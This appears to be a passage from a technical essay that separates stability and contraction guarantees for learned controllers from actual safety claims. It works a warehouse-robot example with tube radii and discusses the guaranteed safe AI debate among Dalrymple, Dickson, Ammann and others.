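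An external latch avoids that dependence. It is a switch outside the learned model that, once someone triggers it, overrides the policy's commands until an authorized person resets it. The override has to leave the machine stable. In a Youla-REN, the latch can cut off the network's correction and let the base controller bring the plant to rest, whereas cutting every command could leave an unstable plant uncontrolled. Two copies of the system with the latch in different positions will never converge, so the combined system is not contracting. The network and the base controller still keep their guarantees in either position.

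## How stability results come to be read as safety claims

Control theorists know that a stable machine can still hit a wall or do the wrong task, but papers on learned controllers often introduce a stability proof with the word "safe". A reader who remembers the introduction better than the theorem may think the proof covers collisions, bystanders and goals.

### What papers write and what they prove

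In *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022) call stability "a fundamental safety constraint in control theory". They motivate their work with self-driving cars and healthcare devices, where unsafe behaviour could be fatal. They prove that, with probability 1, a system with random disturbances eventually enters a chosen region and stays there.

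The certificate is a nonnegative function V of the state. Wherever V is above a threshold, it falls by at least ε per step on average. A system that starts at V = 100 with ε = 0.1 therefore takes at most 1,000 steps on average to get below the threshold. Outside the chosen region, V exceeds the threshold by a fixed margin. Because of this margin, a system that is below the threshold has at most some probability p < 1 of leaving the region. The probability that it leaves N times is at most p^N, so with p = 0.5, the chance of ten departures is at most 0.1%.

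The theorem does not limit where the system goes before it settles or during a departure. This hardly matters for one of the test cases, a pendulum that has to end up upright, but the theorem also allows a car to leave its lane twice before staying in it forever.

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) offers "high-probability safety guarantees in terms of stability". Here safety means staying in the policy's region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the machine returns to its resting point. The learner collects data only inside the part of this region it has already established, then uses the data to enlarge the region and improve the policy. This definition makes sense for a robot that learns by trial and error, because the robot can recover from its experiments, but it does not cover collisions. For the robot that follows x(t+1) = 0.9x(t)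 + 0.1·goal, the region of attraction is the whole plane, including the obstacle. The paper mentions that other work on model-based learning defines safety by limits on the state, so an attentive reader can tell which meaning applies.

*Extended Neural Contractive Dynamical Systems* (Beik-Mohammadi et al., 2025) opens its abstract by calling stability guarantees crucial for ensuring that a robot "does not take undesirable or potentially harmful actions". The paper proves that the learned velocity field contracts. Contraction alone does not prevent harmful actions such as collisions, so the paper adds a separate matrix that changes the velocity to keep the robot out of obstacles.

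Gokhale and colleagues (2026) write that recurrent networks need stability and robustness guarantees "to prevent divergent behaviors and ensure safe operation". Their theorems give conditions on a network's weights under which the network contracts. In one application, they close a feedback loop with a slow integral controller, which keeps adjusting its command until the error is gone, so that a contracting network's output follows a target. They test this on a learned model of a two-tank system. But a liquid level can converge to its target and still rise above the tank's rim on the way.

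Other researchers distinguish stability from safety. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, group Lyapunov functions, barrier functions and contraction metrics under a title about safe control, but they define stability, safety and contraction separately. Safety means that trajectories from the allowed starting states never enter the unsafe set. They also describe a controller that must satisfy a barrier condition exactly but may relax its stability condition for a penalty. When the two conditions conflict, the robot stops making progress towards its goal to stay safe.

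Revay and colleagues claim only that recurrent equilibrium networks have built-in guarantees "relevant to safety critical systems". In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) warns that the safety of learned world models "cannot be inferred from predictive accuracy alone". Yu reviews 163 works and asks which measurements would connect a model's behaviour to the safety of the closed loop and of real operations.

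### How the meaning shifts

In these sentences, Gokhale and Beik-Mohammadi and their colleagues describe stability as necessary for safety. They do not claim that it is sufficient, but a hurried reader can easily infer that it is. Stability is not always necessary, either. A parked robot is safe among fixed obstacles without being contracting, and a safety filter that steers a robot around an obstacle can destroy contraction.

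The word "safe" also has different meanings in neighbouring fields. In formal methods, the study of mathematical proofs about computer systems, a safety property requires that something bad never happens, so every violation occurs at a definite moment. The guarantee of Ansaripour and colleagues is not a safety property in this sense, because no finite recording could show that a system will never settle. AI researchers use the word more broadly. In a footnote to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) say they mean "the most important specifications of correct behaviour". When an engineer writes "safe" to mean "does not diverge", some readers may understand it in this broader sense.

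The word "robust" causes similar confusion. Revay and colleagues call a model robust if a small change in its input changes its output only a little. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI systems that "reliably and robustly avoid harmful or dangerous behaviours", meaning that the systems keep behaving well in difficult conditions. A controller that commands full throttle whatever its sensors read has an incremental gain of zero, so it is as robust as possible in the first sense, but it would be dangerous in most vehicles.

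As people repeat a theorem, they can also come to describe it as covering more than it does. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), gives an example from the Mars rover Perseverance. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the landing software was free of certain internal faults, but their proof did not cover the physical landing or a short circuit in the computer. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions, so even a perfect proof about the software would not address the other 80%.

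Kim describes a paper on barrier functions in which the researchers state a theorem for a general class of machines, test only a robot that can stop instantly, and conclude that their system is safe. A paper on contraction can similarly prove that a network contracts for all weights, report accident-free simulations of a controller that contains the network, and call the controller safe. The theorem covers the network and the simulations cover the tested conditions, but neither covers the deployed machine.

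### When instability is the main danger

Calling a stability result a safety result is reasonable in many control problems, where losing stability is the accident to be prevented. A drone that loses stability falls, and a power grid that loses it can black out. The safe states of such systems may be roughly those near a chosen operating point, in which case a proof that the system stays near that point is also a proof of safety.

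A Lyapunov function is an energy-like quantity that decreases along trajectories. Dawson and colleagues show that every Lyapunov function yields a family of barrier functions, because a trajectory that starts below some level of the function stays below it. If the allowed starting states lie below a level and all the unsafe states lie above it, the stability certificate also proves safety.

A contraction proof can also support a safety claim if it comes with numbers. Suppose a hovering drone and its controller form a contracting loop with K = 2 and α = 0.9, and wind shifts the next state by at most 0.02. For simplicity, count only position, in metres. A drone that starts 0.3 metres from its hover point then stays within 0.6 metres of it. The proof therefore rules out a collision with a ceiling one metre from the hover point, but not with a lamp half a metre from it.

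The defence fails when the transient is large compared with the distance to the limits, or when the proof shows only that the system settles eventually. It is also weak for machines that are stable without control. A wheeled delivery robot stays where it is when its motors stop, and most of its risk comes from where it drives, so a proof of stability removes little of that risk.

Stability can be part of the danger. If a robot arm traps a worker's hand against a table, the controller treats the hand as a disturbance and keeps pushing towards the planned position.

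### The full argument from contraction to safety

Suppose a warehouse robot has a contracting recurrent network in its controller, and someone concludes that the robot is safe. The conclusion needs the following premises.

1. **The closed loop is contracting.** The robot and its controller together contract, with known K and α, at every state near the planned path. The evidence is a joint certificate for the loop, or a small-gain or Youla argument that allows for errors in the robot's model.
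2. **The errors have a known limit.** Model errors and outside disturbances together shift the next state by at most w. The evidence is measurements over the loads, speeds and floors in actual use, plus a justified limit on how much the error can vary between measurements.
3. **The plan is safe with clearance.** The robot starts on a planned path whose distance from every forbidden state exceeds the tube radius K·w/(1 − α), with allowance for the robot's body and its motion between time steps. The evidence is a geometric check of each plan against an up-to-date map.
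4. **The specification captures what people want.** The forbidden states include the harms that matter, and the robot's goal is the intended one. The evidence is a hazard analysis, reports of past incidents, review by the people who work near the robot, and tests in situations where the intended goal and a plausible wrong one call for different behaviour.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that the robot avoids the forbidden states, and premise 4 connects that result to safety in the ordinary sense. The original observation, that the network is contracting, is not one of the premises. It can help establish premise 1, for example through the Youla construction, but someone who certifies the whole loop directly does not need it.

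With K = 1.5, α = 0.95 and w = 1 cm, the tube radius is 30 cm. If the robot's body extends 15 cm from its centre, the planned path must stay at least 45 cm from the shelves, plus a small allowance for motion between steps. The table shows what happens to a plan with a clearance of 50 cm when one thing changes.

| Change | Premise affected | Clearance needed | Clearance available |
|---|---|---|---|
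| None | – | 45 cm | 50 cm |
| A heavy load slows contraction to α = 0.97 | 1 | 65 cm | 50 cm |
| A worn wheel doubles w | 2 | 75 cm | 50 cm |
| Someone moves a shelf 10 cm towards the path | 3 | 45 cm | 40 cm |
| A worker steps into the aisle | 4 | 45 cm from shelves | 50 cm from shelves |

In the last row the numbers still look fine, because the specification mentions only shelves. The robot can satisfy it and hit the worker.

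The premises also need different kinds of support. A computer can check a proof of premise 1, but premise 2 depends on measurement and premise 4 on judgement. If premise 1 is certain and an engineer is 95% confident in each of the other three, the engineer can be at least 85% confident in the conclusion. Better measurements of the disturbances might raise this figure, but a more rigorous proof of premise 1 would not.

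### Contraction within proposals for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that some AI systems should come with a quantitative safety guarantee. In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to.

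The warehouse argument has the same structure. The robot's equations and the limit w form the world model, the list of forbidden states is the specification, and the verifier checks the loop's certificate and the clearance. A contraction certificate supplies one step of the proof by bounding how far the robot can stray from its plan.

A contraction guarantee does not improve the other two parts, the world model and the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, where there is no world model, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, and a probabilistic causal model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3. A recurrent model trained on recordings would be at level 1 whether or not it contracts. They rank specifications from level 0 to level 7. Hand-written rules for limited properties,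 such as "never touch a shelf", are at level 3, and a level 7 specification would encode everything people want in every context.

Partial guarantees are still useful. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research area and notes that guarantees for only some modules leave people less to control actively. Nora Ammann directs a research programme on such guarantees at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Ammann's programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), favours certificates that are hard to find but easy to check, with Lyapunov functions as the standard example. A contraction metric P is one such certificate. Ammann adds that as proofs become easier to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which in the warehouse are premises 2 to 4.

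The programme's first applications are now in cybersecurity, with physical control systems to follow. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, attributes this change to AI capabilities advancing faster than expected.

Dickson mainly objects that proofs apply to symbols, so at best they can guarantee rough approximations of physical behaviour over short periods. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the framework only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches reality.

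Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model has to be true but need not be exact. A proof can use a model in which a temperature stays below 50 degrees, even if the model doesn't predict the exact temperature. The limit w likewise bounds the error without predicting its exact size.

The disagreement is about whether such limits can be both true and tight enough to use. In the warehouse, a true w of 5 cm would give a tube radius of 1.5 metres, which is correct but useless in a narrow aisle. A commenter on Ammann's reply calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible. That criticism seems too sweeping for a robot on a mapped floor, where engineers can measure the errors, but much more plausible for a model of human behaviour.

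The commenter is also wrong that a real guarantee would make it pointless to monitor a system while it runs. The guarantee depends on the world model being accurate enough, and a monitor can check this. In the warehouse, it could compare each measured state with the state predicted one step earlier, and stop the robot when they differ by more than w.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply more broadly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it does not show that they are true.

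Dickson criticizes advocates for promising failure rates of 0%. Agustín Martínez Suñé responds that the approach does not depend on such a rate, because the specification can include probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues give an example of a probabilistic guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n.

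Contraction makes this calculation more useful because the tube already covers errors up to w, so ε has to include only the larger ones. Suppose the chance of a larger error is at most one in a million per step, whatever happened before. At 50 steps per second, an hour has 180,000 steps, so the tube bound holds for the whole hour with probability at least 83%.

Hatfield-Dodds considers a model with billions of weights far too large to verify with formal tools. Steve Omohundro, commenting on Dickson's post, answers that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems if engineers design theirs to be verifiable. Direct parameterization takes this approach for contraction, but contraction is a narrow property, and the successes so far involve much smaller networks.

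Ammann describes another way to avoid verifying the large network. An advanced controller runs the machine while a simpler backup stands by, and the system switches to the backup before the machine can leave the states from which the backup can recover. A contraction certificate is probably most useful here. If the loop formed by the machine and the backup contracts towards a resting point, a ball around that point in the metric P is a set of recoverable states, provided the ball lies inside the safe set. The advanced controller then needs no stability proof, but the switch and the check that triggers it still have to work reliably and in time.

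Another commenter on Dickson's post accepts that engineers can prove a program behaves as intended, but doubts they could prove it harmless to everything else. Such a proof would need a list of every way the program's actions could harm the rest of the world. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour through software, data and rules faces limits in principle as well as in practice.

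Ammann limits the approach to specifying which conditions are acceptable in a particular setting, without trying to change an AI system's goals. Ammann considers it suitable for electrical grids and supply chains but not for chatbots. Contraction certificates suit a similar range of settings. Distance between states is meaningful for a robot's position, but two internal states of a chatbot can be close together while one leads to a harmless answer and the other to a harmful one.

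### Stating a contraction claim precisely

Kim advises that every safety claim name the set the system stays in and the conditions under which the claim holds. The claim should also specify whether it covers motion between time steps. A contraction claim should also give K, α and the metric, and specify whether it applies to the network or the whole loop and whether the evidence is a construction, a verified region or a set of samples. It should apply to the weights and software in use. Ammann suggests using cryptographic authentication to tie a proof to a particular system.

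The sentence about safe operation from Gokhale and colleagues is a useful one to rewrite. A reader may take from it that contraction makes recurrent networks operate safely despite noise and model uncertainty. For one of their architectures, a claim that the mathematics supports is:

In the network dx/dt = −x + Ψ(Wx + Bu), every activation in Ψ has a slope between 0 and 1. If the weights W satisfy the matrix inequality with metric P and rate c, any two state trajectories under the same constant input approach each other at rate c, measured in P. A disturbance that changes dx/dt by at most d, also measured in P, eventually moves the state by at most d/c.

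For example, if c = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the lasting effect is at most 0.2. The claim still covers noise, and it covers model uncertainty to the extent that d accounts for it. It no longer includes the word "safe" because neither a machine nor a forbidden state appears in the theorem.

For the warehouse robot, a claim about safety could read:

> With loads up to 20 kg and speeds up to 1 m/s, the robot's body does not touch a mapped shelf at any sampled instant. This assumes that the robot starts on its planned path, that the path keeps its centre at least 50 cm from every shelf, and that errors and disturbances shift its position by at most 1 cm per step. A program has verified that the robot and its controller together contract under these conditions, with K = 1.5 and α = 0.95.

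A warehouse manager who reads this can see that it does not mention people.
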